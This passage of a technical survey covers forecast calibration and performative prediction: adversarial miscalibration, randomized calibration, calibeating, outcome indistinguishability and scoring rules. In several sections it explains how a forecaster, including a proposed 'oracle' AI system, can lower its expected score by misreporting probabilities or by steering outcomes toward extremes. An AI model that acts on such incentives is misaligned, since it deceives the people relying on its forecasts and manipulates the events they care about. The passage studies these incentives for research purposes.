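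*Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot 2013) describes a simpler, deterministic adversary, in which nature makes it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5. The description refers to Oakes's proof and Dawid's 1985 comment on that proof.

An environment that sees the forecasts can make one of Dawid's example forecasters miscalibrated. This forecaster believes that it snows each day with the same unknown probability, and at first considers all values of that probability equally likely. After r snowy days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2).

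| Day | Snowy days so far | Forecast | Weather | Outcome minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 0 | 0.500 | no snow | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0 of 1 | 0.333 | snow | +0.667 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.500 | no snow | −0.500 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.400 | snow | +0.600 |
| 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.500 | no snow | −0.500 |
| 6 | 2 of 5 | 0.429 | snow | +0.571 |

It snows on half of all days, and the average forecast tends to 0.5. But it never snows when the forecast is 0.5 and always snows when the forecast is lower. At the start, the forecaster assigned probability zero to this outcome.

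No other deterministic forecaster does better. Any such forecaster is off by at least 0.5 every day, and its errors at any one forecast value all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel out.

Belot proves that such failures are typical in a topological sense. Two players take turns adding finite strings of bits to a growing sequence, and a property is typical if the second player can force it whatever the first one writes. To spoil a given forecaster's calibration, the second player writes bits against the forecasts until the average error is at least about 0.25, either on days with forecasts below 0.5 or on the remaining days, and does the same on every later turn. There are only countably many computable forecasters, so a typical sequence spoils the calibration of them all. Belot therefore asks whether Bayesians can rationally be certain of succeeding at something at which they typically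 fail. This objection is only as strong as the case for using this sense of "typical". The second player can also alternate ever longer runs of 0s and 1s, so a typical sequence has no long-run frequency of snow, whereas a series of coin tosses almost always has a long-run frequency of heads.

### Random forecasts

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found that a forecaster who may randomize can be calibrated whatever Nature does. They had written up the result by 1991 but could not publish it until 1998. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected it as impossible.

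*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the order of moves, which is crucial. The forecaster first chooses a probability distribution over forecasts. Nature sees this distribution and chooses a probability of rain. The players draw the actual forecast and the actual weather only after both choices. Nature may know the forecaster's program and all past draws, but not today's draw.

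Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin each day to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51. An adversarial nature would make it rain on the 0.49 days and keep the 0.51 days dry, but it cannot tell in advance which days are which. Over many days, it therefore rains about equally often at both values. If it rains half the time, each forecast is off by about 0.01. If it rains more often, the forecaster notices and moves to higher values.

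If Nature sees the draw before it acts, randomizing the forecast doesn't help, and the adversary from the table wins. This limits what the theorem offers an embedded predictor, because anyone who reads a published forecast and reacts before the outcome has seen the draw. They are in the same position as someone with a copy of the predictor that uses the same random bits. The theorem therefore lets the environment react in any way to earlier forecasts, but not to the current one.

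### The minimax proof

Hart's proof, which dates from 1995, starts from an easier problem. Suppose the forecaster knows Nature's strategy, which may itself be random. The forecaster can then work out the probability of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest of N evenly spaced values. The calibration error after T days is

K = Σ (n(d)/T) · |ā(d) − d|,

where d runs over the N values, n(d) is the number of days with forecast d, and ā(d) is the fraction of those days on which it rained. Rounding contributes at most 1/(2N) to this error. Chance contributes at most ½√(N/T) on average, since it may rain more or less often than the probabilities imply. If T is at least N³, the two together come to at most 1/N. With 10 values, 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of at most 10%, while an error of 1% takes 100 values and a million days.

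So the forecaster has a good reply to each strategy of Nature that it knows. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, if a player in a finite game where both players may randomize can secure some payoff against each known strategy of the opponent, then that player has a single strategy that secures it against all of them. This game is finite because it has finitely many days and finitely many possible forecasts. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that keeps the expected error at or below 1/N without knowing Nature's strategy.

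The proof does not construct this strategy, and searching for it would be infeasible. A forecaster with 11 possible forecasts on each of ten days has 11^1023 deterministic strategies to randomize over, by the formula in *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011). Other proofs provide simple, explicit algorithms.

### How fast the error can shrink

Researchers usually state the error as a total over T days, which is T · K. Hart's argument gives a total of order T^(2/3), the same as Foster and Vohra's original bound. If Nature tosses a fair coin, chance alone produces an error of order T^(1/2). Nobody narrowed this gap for two decades. *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* (Qiao and Valiant, 2020) proved that Nature can force an error of order T^0.528. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) raised this to T^0.54389 and gave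 the first forecaster that beats T^(2/3), though by an unspecified amount in the exponent. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288.

| Result | Growth of the total error | Value for a million days, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Achievable: Foster and Vohra's original bound | T^0.6667 | 10,000 |
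| Achievable: Dai and Fishelson | T^0.6629 | 9,500 |
| Unavoidable: Dagan and colleagues | T^0.5439 | 1,830 |
| Unavoidable: Qiao and Valiant | T^0.528 | 1,470 |
| Unavoidable: fair coin | T^0.5 | 1,000 |

The improvement is tiny in practice. Dagan and colleagues obtain it by translating the problem into a board game, based on an earlier one by Qiao and Valiant. Each cell in a row stands for a range of forecasts. A plus sign means that the forecasts in that range have been too low so far, and a minus sign means that they have been too high. In each round, the first player points to an empty cell. The second player puts a sign in it, and may first remove any minus signs to its left and any plus signs to its right. The removals represent errors that the forecaster can cancel. For example, if it has rained too often on days with a forecast of 60%, and today's probability is 40%, announcing 60%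 today should bring that record closer to the truth. The first player tries to leave as many signs on the board as possible. If the second player can always keep the number of signs from growing faster than a certain rate, a forecaster can achieve a calibration error that grows more slowly than T^(2/3).

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) finds that all existing calibration measures are far from truthful, meaning that forecasters can considerably lower their expected penalty by misreporting their beliefs. Misreporting does not lower the expected penalty under the Brier score, because that score is proper.

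The adversary that Dagan and colleagues use to force an error of T^0.54389 ignores the forecasts. The best known lower bound therefore doesn't depend on nature's ability to react to them, although that ability may still affect where the optimal error falls between the known lower and upper bounds.

Dagan and colleagues relied on the minimax theorem for their forecaster, so they did not give an efficient algorithm for it. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, gave one that runs in polynomial time and whose error bound still grows more slowly than T^(2/3). Calibration is harder when there are many possible outcomes. According to *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (2025), all earlier algorithms needed a number of days that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

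### Calibration without randomness

Gupta and Ramdas change the rules so that the forecaster no longer needs a hidden draw. The forecaster announces a narrow interval, such as "30% to 50%", and Nature sees it before choosing the weather. The day then counts as a forecast of whichever end is closer to the outcome, 50% if it rains and 30% if it doesn't.

Suppose the permitted values are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a value is in good order if its rain frequency lies within 10 percentage points of it. If some value is in good order, the forecaster announces it alone. Otherwise the forecaster finds two neighbouring values where it has rained too often at the lower one and too rarely at the upper one, and announces the interval between them. For example, if it has rained on 45% of the days recorded at 30% and on 38% of those recorded at 50%, the forecaster announces the interval from 30% to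 50%. Rain would then raise the frequency at 50%, and a dry day would lower the frequency at 30%, so either outcome improves the record.

Such a pair always exists when the frequency of rain is outside the permitted range for every forecast value. The range for 10% starts at zero, so it must have rained too often on days with that forecast. It must have rained too rarely on days with a 90% forecast, since the range there ends at 100%. Somewhere between these two values, "too often" must change to "too rarely".

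With m values, the error beyond the permitted margin is at most m/T after T days. In the example, it is at most 0.005 after 1,000 days. Gupta and Ramdas prove that under the usual rules, with random forecasts and the same fixed margin, no forecaster can guarantee a rate better than 1/√T. The faster rate here comes from more generous scoring. Without a limit on the intervals' width, a forecaster could announce "0% to 100%" every day and have a perfect record. Gupta and Ramdas defend narrow intervals by comparing them to a bookmaker's slightly different prices for buying and selling a bet, and argue that for most users "30%, give or take a little" is as useful as 30%.

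The other way to avoid randomness is to relax the test. In the table of snow forecasts, the forecaster fails because the test separates forecasts of exactly 0.5 from those just below it. Foster and Hart's *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) replaces such sharp divisions with continuous ones, so that nearby forecasts count towards each group in nearly the same proportions. The snow forecaster passes this test because its forecasts on snowy and snowless days both approach 0.5 and so end up in the same groups. Foster and Hart show that some deterministic forecaster passes it on every sequence. Their proof uses a fixed point, much as logical inductors use one to set prices against traders whose orders vary continuously.

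Finding a fixed point can require a lot of computation. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no deterministic polynomial-time forecaster can guarantee a small error of this relaxed kind when the number of outcomes is large. A randomized forecaster only has to solve a linear programming problem each day.

### Why calibration is a weak score

Calibration is no evidence of knowledge if a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates this with a place where it rains every other day, starting on day 1.

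| Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The third forecaster knows the pattern, as the first does, but its forecasts are too cautious to be calibrated. They still get a much better Brier score than forecasting 50% every day.

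Write aₛ for the outcome on day s, cₛ for the forecast, and ā(c) for the fraction of rainy days among all the days with forecast c. The three scores after t days are

Brier score: B = (1/t) Σ (aₛ − cₛ)²,

calibration score: K = (1/t) Σ (ā(cₛ) − cₛ)²,

refinement score: R = (1/t) Σ (aₛ − ā(cₛ))²,

and B = K + R. (This K squares the distances that Hart's version leaves unsquared. One tends to zero exactly when the other does.) To see why the scores add up, take all the days with the same forecast. Their average squared distance from the forecast equals their variance plus the squared distance between their mean and the forecast.

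In these terms, a forecaster sorts the days into groups, which R measures, and labels each group with a number, which K measures. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Foster and Vohra quote, found that optimistic pundits gave rosy scenarios a 65% probability, but only 15% of them came true. If we treat these scenarios as one group, the calibration score is (0.65 − 0.15)² = 0.25 and the refinement score is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The Brier score is their sum, 0.3775, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If the pundits had given the same scenarios 15%, it would have been 0.1275.

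Stricter tests of calibration do not solve the problem. Foster and Vohra report that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can, in the long run, be calibrated on even days, on days after rain, and on every other set of days that a program can pick out in advance, all at once. They also describe a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of days and that, with probability at least 1 − ε, pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. Sandroni proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any such test with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence. The proof also uses the minimax theorem. Nature has no random strategy that defeats every forecaster, because a forecaster who announced the probabilities implied by that strategy would pass with probability at least 1 − ε.

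### Calibeating

Foster and Hart conclude that one should judge experts by the Brier score, and ask whether a forecaster can become calibrated without losing expertise. With hindsight this is easy, as in the pundits' case, because one can replace each label with the frequency that its group turned out to have. "Calibeating" is their word for making the same improvement while the forecasts are still coming in. One forecaster calibeats another if its Brier score is lower by at least the other's calibration score, apart from an error that vanishes in the long run.

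A very simple rule does this. When the other forecaster says 70%, announce the fraction of earlier days with a forecast of 70% on which it rained. If the other forecaster uses m different values, the Brier score of the new forecasts exceeds the refinement score of the old ones by at most

m · (ln t + 1)/t

after t days. With 11 values, this is 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. The bound holds on every sequence, even if Nature sees the new forecasts before choosing the weather.

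The new forecasts are deterministic, so Oakes's result still applies and they need not be calibrated. If the other forecaster announces the same number every day, the rule gives the running frequency of snow, almost exactly as the forecaster in the table of snow forecasts did. The Brier score there tends to 0.25, the refinement score of a constant forecast on that sequence, so the guarantee holds even though calibration fails completely.

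A forecaster applying the rule to their own forecasts would have to announce a value c for which the frequency of rain on past days with forecast c was exactly c. Such a fixed point may not exist, so Foster and Hart again use randomization to construct a forecaster that calibeats another and is itself calibrated.

In *Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart examine whether these results depend on squared errors, and show that calibration does not. A calibrated forecaster is also calibrated under every bounded proper score, with a calibration score of at most a constant times √K. This matters to people who act on forecasts because every decision problem defines a proper score, namely the loss from choosing the action that would be best if the forecast were right. The calibration score then equals their average regret, which is how much better they could have done by responding to the actual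 frequency of rain at each forecast value. Calibrated forecasts therefore leave them with almost none of this regret, whatever their preferences, provided their losses are bounded. They can still do badly if the forecasts are uninformative, such as 50% every day.

Whether one forecaster calibeats another depends on the score. In Foster and Hart's example, forecaster b says 20% on five days and 80% on five others, while c says 50% on six days, 100% on two and 0% on two. Both are perfectly calibrated. On the scale used in the formulas above, c has a Brier score of 0.15 and b has one of 0.16, so c calibeats b. Under the spherical score, another standard measure, c gets 0.1757 and b gets 0.1754, so b does better. The simple rule of using past frequencies still works for every proper score that changes smoothly enough with the forecast, but not for every bounded proper score.

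### Observers with limited computing power

Sandroni's theorem allows both the test and the forecaster unlimited computation. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, limit the tests and ask what a predictor needs to pass them. They study a population instead of a sequence. For each individual i, such as a patient, Nature has a probability p*ᵢ of a positive outcome, such as survival for five years, and the predictor gives a probability pᵢ. Nature's probabilities may all be 0 or 1.

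A test A receives a randomly chosen individual and an outcome. The outcome is either the real one, oᵢ*, or one that somebody has drawn at random with the predictor's probability pᵢ, written oᵢ. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests, with tolerance ε, if every test A in the class satisfies

|Pr[A(i, oᵢ*) = 1] − Pr[A(i, oᵢ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

No test in the class can then tell the real world from the predictor's model of it, except with a small advantage.

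Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no fast program can tell the two groups apart. A predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival passes every fast test, although all its probabilities are wrong. The same reasoning justifies a forecast of 10% for each possible value of a digit of π that is too far out to compute. By contrast, if it rains only on odd-numbered days, a forecast of 50% every day fails a simple test that outputs 1 when the day is odd and it rained. For a random day, the test outputs 1 with probability 1/2 in reality and 1/4 in the model.

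Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels by how much information about the predictor is available to the tests. They imagine a medical board that audits a program that predicts survival.

| Level | What the board sees, besides patients and outcomes | Sufficient size of the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| No access | nothing | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample access | the prediction for each patient in the sample | O(s/ε²) |
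| Oracle access | predictions for any q patients it asks about | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | the program itself | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

Size here means the number of elementary operations in a circuit that computes the predictions, s is the size of the tests, and d is the number of bits that describe a patient. In the last row, s may be any fixed polynomial in d and the length of the program. None of these bounds depends on how complicated Nature is.

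### Calibration within groups

The first two levels match conditions that researchers had introduced to make predictions fair to different groups. Multi-accuracy requires the average prediction to be about right within every group in some collection, and multicalibration requires the predictions to be calibrated within each of those groups.

The connection is easiest to see when the test has no access to the predictions. For a group S, let the test output 1 if the patient belongs to S and survived. Its advantage is the fraction of patients in S times the error in their average prediction. If S contains 20% of all patients, and the predictor gives them an average survival probability of 50% when 70% survive, the advantage is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the predictor fails at any tolerance below that. With sample access, the test can also require the prediction to have a particular value, so it can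 check calibration instead of only the average.

The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) treats ordinary calibration in the same way, as indistinguishability for an observer who sees only predictions and outcomes. In multicalibration, the observer also sees whether the individual belongs to a given group. A calibrated predictor can be useless to some patients because its errors for one group may cancel its errors for another, and an observer who cannot see the groups will not notice. Gopalan and Hu also point out that multicalibration for a rich collection of groups guarantees predictions with low loss, which calibration alone does not. The available data and computing power limit how rich the collection can be. Roth's talk *Calibration in the Age of AI* (2026) presented lower bounds, from two papers written with the help of AI, that settle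 how much data multicalibration requires.

### The price of passing tests that can query the predictor

The algorithm that builds these predictors starts with any predictor and searches for a test that the predictor fails. It uses that test to correct the predictions, then repeats the search. Each correction brings the predictor closer to Nature's probabilities by at least a fixed amount, so the process ends after O(1/ε²) rounds.

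How fast the predictor grows depends on what the corrections contain. At the first two levels, each correction adds a copy of a test, and the size grows steadily. With oracle access, a test may query the predictor q times, so the new predictor has to contain q copies of the old one, which multiplies its size by about q in every round. If the constants hidden in the O were 1, then q = 10 and ε = 0.1 would give 100 rounds and a factor of 10^100. With code access, the tests may grow with the length of the program they inspect. Each round then raises the size to some power, and the exponent in the final bound reaches 2^100, or about 10^30.

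A better algorithm could not avoid this growth altogether. Dwork and colleagues prove that, under plausible assumptions in complexity theory, some environments have no efficient predictor at the oracle level, even though every test is fast. They divide the population into parts and make the outcomes in each part depend on a harder function than in the part before. Each function can be computed quickly given values of the previous one, so a fast test can check the predictions in one part by querying the predictor on individuals in the part before. To pass all the tests, the predictor has to compute the hardest function, which none of the tests could do alone. The same result holds for code access, since a test that has the predictor's code can run it to get the predictions it needs.

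Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those that courts use, can run much stronger tests if they can query the algorithm than if they see only its past predictions. Their results also imply that a predictor can be wrong about nearly everyone and still pass every test that anyone has time to run.

A test with code access contains the predictor's program, like the environment in the diagonal argument. The predictor can still pass because the tests check the outcomes but do not cause them. Nature's probabilities stay the same whatever the predictor does. The algorithm needs this because each correction moves the predictions towards a fixed target. If doctors treated patients differently after seeing their risk scores, each correction could also move the target.

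## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Doctors act on risk scores, and by doing so they can prevent the predicted outcome or bring it about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives an example of each. A program that predicts a high risk of readmission can prompt extra care that keeps the patient out of hospital. If a program predicts death, doctors can respond by withdrawing life-saving treatment and so fulfil the forecast. Machine learning researchers call such forecasts performative.

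In the simplest model, the environment is again a function, here called f, that turns an announced probability p into the actual probability f(p). The function rises with p if the forecast is self-fulfilling, falls if it is self-defeating, and is constant if nobody reacts. Unlike Nature in the theory of calibration, this environment follows a fixed rule and reacts to the number the forecaster actually announces. The model puts no limit on the forecaster's computing time.

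### When a correct forecast exists

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people's reactions to a public forecast can make it wrong. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954. They used a theorem from topology to prove that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, some forecast is correct even after everyone has reacted to it.

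For a single event, the proof starts from the fact that f(p) is a probability, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The difference f(p) − p is therefore zero or positive at p = 0, and zero or negative at p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there f(p) = p. With three or more possible outcomes, the forecast is a list of probabilities, and Brouwer's fixed point theorem gives the same result.

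The theorem does not say how to find the correct forecast, and there may be several. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The response is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct. If the slope of f is always between −1 and 1, and stays away from both, there is only one correct forecast.

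If f jumps, there may be no p for which f(p) = p. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine policy makers who order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases exceeds 50%. If distancing always prevents the cases and nothing else does, then f(p) is 1 up to p = 0.5 and 0 above it. Every forecast is wrong by at least 0.5, as with Oakes's adversary. How much this matters depends on the size of the jump. In Perdomo's example, f(p) is p + 0.01 up to p = 0.5 and p − 0.01 above it, so no forecast is exactly right, but the error is only one percentage point.

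### Why the correct forecast may not score best

Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. Solving p = 0.2 + 0.6p gives p = 0.5, the only correct forecast. To find the expected squared error of any forecast p, write q for f(p). The event happens with probability q, leaving an error of (1 − p)², and otherwise the error is p². The average is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² measures inaccuracy and q(1 − q) measures unpredictability, as in the split into calibration and refinement scores. Normally the forecaster cannot change how unpredictable the event is. Here the forecaster can, because q depends on p. Substituting q = 0.2 + 0.6p gives a total of 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p).

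| Forecast p | Actual probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The correct forecast gets the worst Brier score of all. A forecaster who wants a low score announces 0 or 1, which makes the event easier to predict. Log loss penalizes such extreme forecasts, but it also rewards dishonesty. A forecaster who announces about 17% gives the event a probability of 30% and has an average loss of 0.96 bits, compared with 1 bit for the honest forecast.

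No other proper scoring rule removes the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there is a function f with a single fixed point at which the forecaster can improve the expected score by announcing a different forecast. This holds even if f must have a slope below 1 everywhere, which dampens the forecaster's influence.

Such cases are also typical. Misstating a correct forecast by δ adds inaccuracy of order δ² when δ is small. But it also shifts the actual probability in proportion to δ, which usually changes the unpredictability in proportion to δ too. A small enough misstatement in one direction therefore reduces unpredictability by more than it adds inaccuracy. The exceptions are functions that are flat at the fixed point, and fixed points where the unpredictability is at its maximum. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if f is drawn at random from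 a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no correct forecast is also the best-scoring one, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

In the bank example, the correct forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so the Brier score does not favour the one that saves the bank. The lowest error, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability of a run 94.6%. Oesterheld and colleagues are concerned with such incentives because some researchers have proposed "oracle" AI systems, which only make predictions, as a safer alternative to systems that act.

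### How far from honest, and at what price

The error is small if the forecaster has little influence. Let L be the steepest slope of f. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast p of a single event differs from the actual probability by at most L · |p − 0.5|, which is never more than L/2. If L is below 1, p differs from the correct forecast by at most L/(1 − L) · |p − 0.5|.

For example, let f(p) = 0.28 + 0.3p, for which the correct forecast is 0.4. The best-scoring forecast is 0.325, which gives the event a probability of 0.3775. The difference between these two numbers, 0.0525, exactly equals the first bound. Oesterheld and colleagues find in simulations that their bounds are tight for linear functions with slopes up to 0.5. Above that slope, the best-scoring forecast is always 0 or 1. They also simulated 948 random linear responses with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring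 forecast was at an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the actual probabilities and 0.15 from the correct forecast.

For a single event, a different scoring rule can make the dishonesty as small as one likes. Every smooth proper rule comes from a convex function G, and a forecaster who announces p when the actual probability is q expects the score G(p) + G′(p)(q − p). Setting q = f(p) and the derivative to zero gives the best forecast between 0 and 1:

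p − f(p) = f′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

For the Brier score, G′/G″ is p − 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues instead use exponential functions, G(p) = e^(Kp), for which the ratio is 1/K everywhere. A large K therefore keeps the forecast close to the actual probability. With K = 60 and a slope of at most 0.6, the two differ by at most one percentage point.

This accuracy requires very uneven stakes, because G″ also determines how much a small error lowers the expected score. With K = 60, the same small error lowers it about 22,000 times as much near 67% as near 50%. A human expert paid by this score would stand to gain or lose a fortune near 67% and a few cents near 50%, and an AI system trained on it might never learn to forecast well where the stakes are low. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. For three or more outcomes,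 no proper rule gives the guarantee, and when influence is weak, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to the influence.

The exponential rule still favours some correct forecasts over others. In the bank example, it leads the forecaster to announce about 90%, while the mirror-image rule, which uses e^(−Kp), leads to about 10%. Whoever chooses the rule therefore has to know which outcome to avoid.

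### Stable and optimal forecasts

The incentive to steer disappears if the forecaster treats the environment's response as given. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines the two goals for any predictive model with adjustable parameters θ. R(θ′, θ) is the expected loss of the model with parameters θ′ on the data that arise when people react to the model with parameters θ.

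- θ is performatively optimal if no other θ′ has R(θ′, θ′) < R(θ, θ).
- θ is performatively stable if no other θ′ has R(θ′, θ) < R(θ, θ).

Someone who deploys a stable model and then collects new data finds no reason in those data to change it. For a single probability and a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the correct ones. In the table above, 0.5 is stable, while 0 and 1 are optimal. In the Covid-19 example, no forecast is stable, and the optimal forecast is 0.5.

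The stable and optimal forecasts can also lie closer together. In a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, with one choice of numbers, a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5) when the forecast is p. The stable forecast is 0.75. The optimal forecast is higher, at 0.833, because raising the forecast makes the coin more predictable, even though the actual probability rises only to 0.767.

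Companies routinely refit their models to new data, which can lead to a stable forecast. In the simple model, each refit replaces p with f(p). If f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p and the first forecast is 0, the forecasts begin 0, 0.2, 0.32, 0.392. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable forecast, 0.5, by 0.6, so after ten refits the distance is 0.003. In the bank example, refitting leads to 10% if the first forecast is below 60% and to 90% if it is above 60%. In the Covid-19 example, the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

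Perdomo and colleagues give a general condition for refitting to converge. Suppose that changing θ by one unit moves the data distribution by at most ε, measured by how far probability must shift to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the loss has a curvature of at least γ in θ, and its gradient changes by at most β per unit of change in θ or in the data. If εβ/γ is below 1, refitting converges to a unique stable point, and each refit multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that f has a slope between −1 and 1.

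If any one of these assumptions fails, refitting can fail too. For example, if the loss is linear in θ, the best reply is always at one end of the permitted range, and refitting can jump from end to end however weak the influence is. When the curvature condition holds, stable and optimal points lie within 2Λε/γ of each other, where Λ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This bound is useful only if influence is weak. For f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p, the bound is 0.6 and the actual distance is 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

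*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that refitting can be useful even when predictions strongly influence outcomes. A video platform displays a video more prominently if it predicts a long watch time, which then increases the actual watch time. Let the actual time be s + βp, where p is the prediction and s depends only on the quality of the video. If β = 1.5, repeated refitting makes the predictions grow without limit. Adding a penalty δp² to the squared error changes each refit to (s + βp)/(1 + δ), which converges if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With δ = 2, the predictions settle at a third of the actual watch times but still rank the videos correctly by s, provided that β is the same for all of them.

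When the response is linear and does not change over time, Hardt can also skip most of the refitting. The forecasts 0, 0.2 and 0.32 differ by 0.2 and then by 0.12. Dividing the second difference by the first gives the slope, 0.6, so the stable forecast is 0.2/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) report in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that refitting also converges for generative models trained on their own output, if generated data make up a small enough share of the training data.

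### Mixing forecasts when nothing is stable

Randomization removes the need for the conditions on f. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove that any no-regret algorithm leads to a stable mixture of models, however the population reacts. A no-regret algorithm is one that, in the long run, does about as well on the data it has seen as the best single model. In the Covid-19 example, if a forecaster always announces the past frequency of outbreaks, the forecasts hover around 50%, much as the snow forecaster's did, and no single forecast would have done noticeably better on the resulting outcomes.

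According to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the remaining instability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. Finding a single stable model can be much harder. Farina and Perdomo cite results showing that the general problem is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as computing Brouwer fixed points, for which nobody knows a fast general method. But *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) proves that a stable mixture can be turned into a single stable model under conditions like those Perdomo and colleagues assumed in 2020.

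Perdomo obtains calibrated forecasts in a similar way. The method first runs an algorithm by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues. For each candidate value p, the algorithm adds up the errors of earlier forecasts, giving more weight to forecasts close to p. It then forecasts a p at which this sum is zero. If the sum is positive for every p, it forecasts 1, and if the sum is negative for every p, it forecasts 0. After n rounds, the final predictor randomly picks one of the n rules used. Its calibration error is of the order of 1/√n, even if f is discontinuous.

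The calibration test has to be continuous, like Foster and Hart's. In the example where f jumps by two percentage points, the predictor can announce 50% or a value just above it, with equal probability. The event then happens about 51% of the time after one forecast and 49% after the other, so the errors cancel.

This predictor has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the highest of any forecast in this environment. Announcing 0 or 1 would have an error of 0.01. Perdomo proves that predictors that pass a rich enough set of calibration tests are performatively stable, but they can still be as far from optimal as possible, as in this example.

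Researchers disagree about whether a predictor's incentive to influence events is a defect. Perdomo argues that a good predictor should steer events, while Oesterheld and colleagues want forecasters to have no such incentive. The example supports their caution, because the forecaster can achieve a squared error of 0.01 either by making the event almost certain or by almost ruling it out. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar debate in which the philosopher Donal Khosrowi rejects both extremes, because embracing influence may let people's values undermine a model's credibility, while cancelling it out may sacrifice real benefits.

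### Forecasting what happens under each response

Sometimes the forecaster can avoid the problem by making a separate forecast for each possible response. In the Covid-19 example, no single probability is correct, but the forecaster can correctly predict many cases without social distancing and few with it. Both forecasts remain correct however policy makers react to them.

Boeken and colleagues prove that a conditional forecast has a correct answer if it affects the outcome only through the variable it conditions on, and no hidden factor affects both that variable and the outcome. If one knows only which variables influence which, the first condition is also necessary to guarantee a correct answer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes conditional forecasts when it predicts temperatures under different air pollution scenarios.

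The condition is often hard to meet. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) discuss a bank that charges more interest if its model predicts a default. The higher rate makes default more likely. The bank could solve this by forecasting the risk of default at each interest rate. But applicants may also rearrange their finances to suit the model, and forecasting at each rate does not remove that effect.

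Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, forecasters may have no reason to give it. Suppose a manager picks whichever of two plans has the higher forecast chance of success. Plan A succeeds with probability 50% and plan B with 25%. An honest forecaster leads the manager to choose A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who correctly gives B a 25% chance but claims that A has only a 20% chance leads the manager to choose B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and has an expected squared error of 0.1875. The false forecast for A is never tested because the manager doesn't carry out that plan.

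Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule that distinguishes better forecasts from worse ones prevents this for every way of reacting to forecasts. For instance, the manager might choose the less predictable plan exactly when the forecasts are correct. They describe three ways around the result, each requiring something extra.

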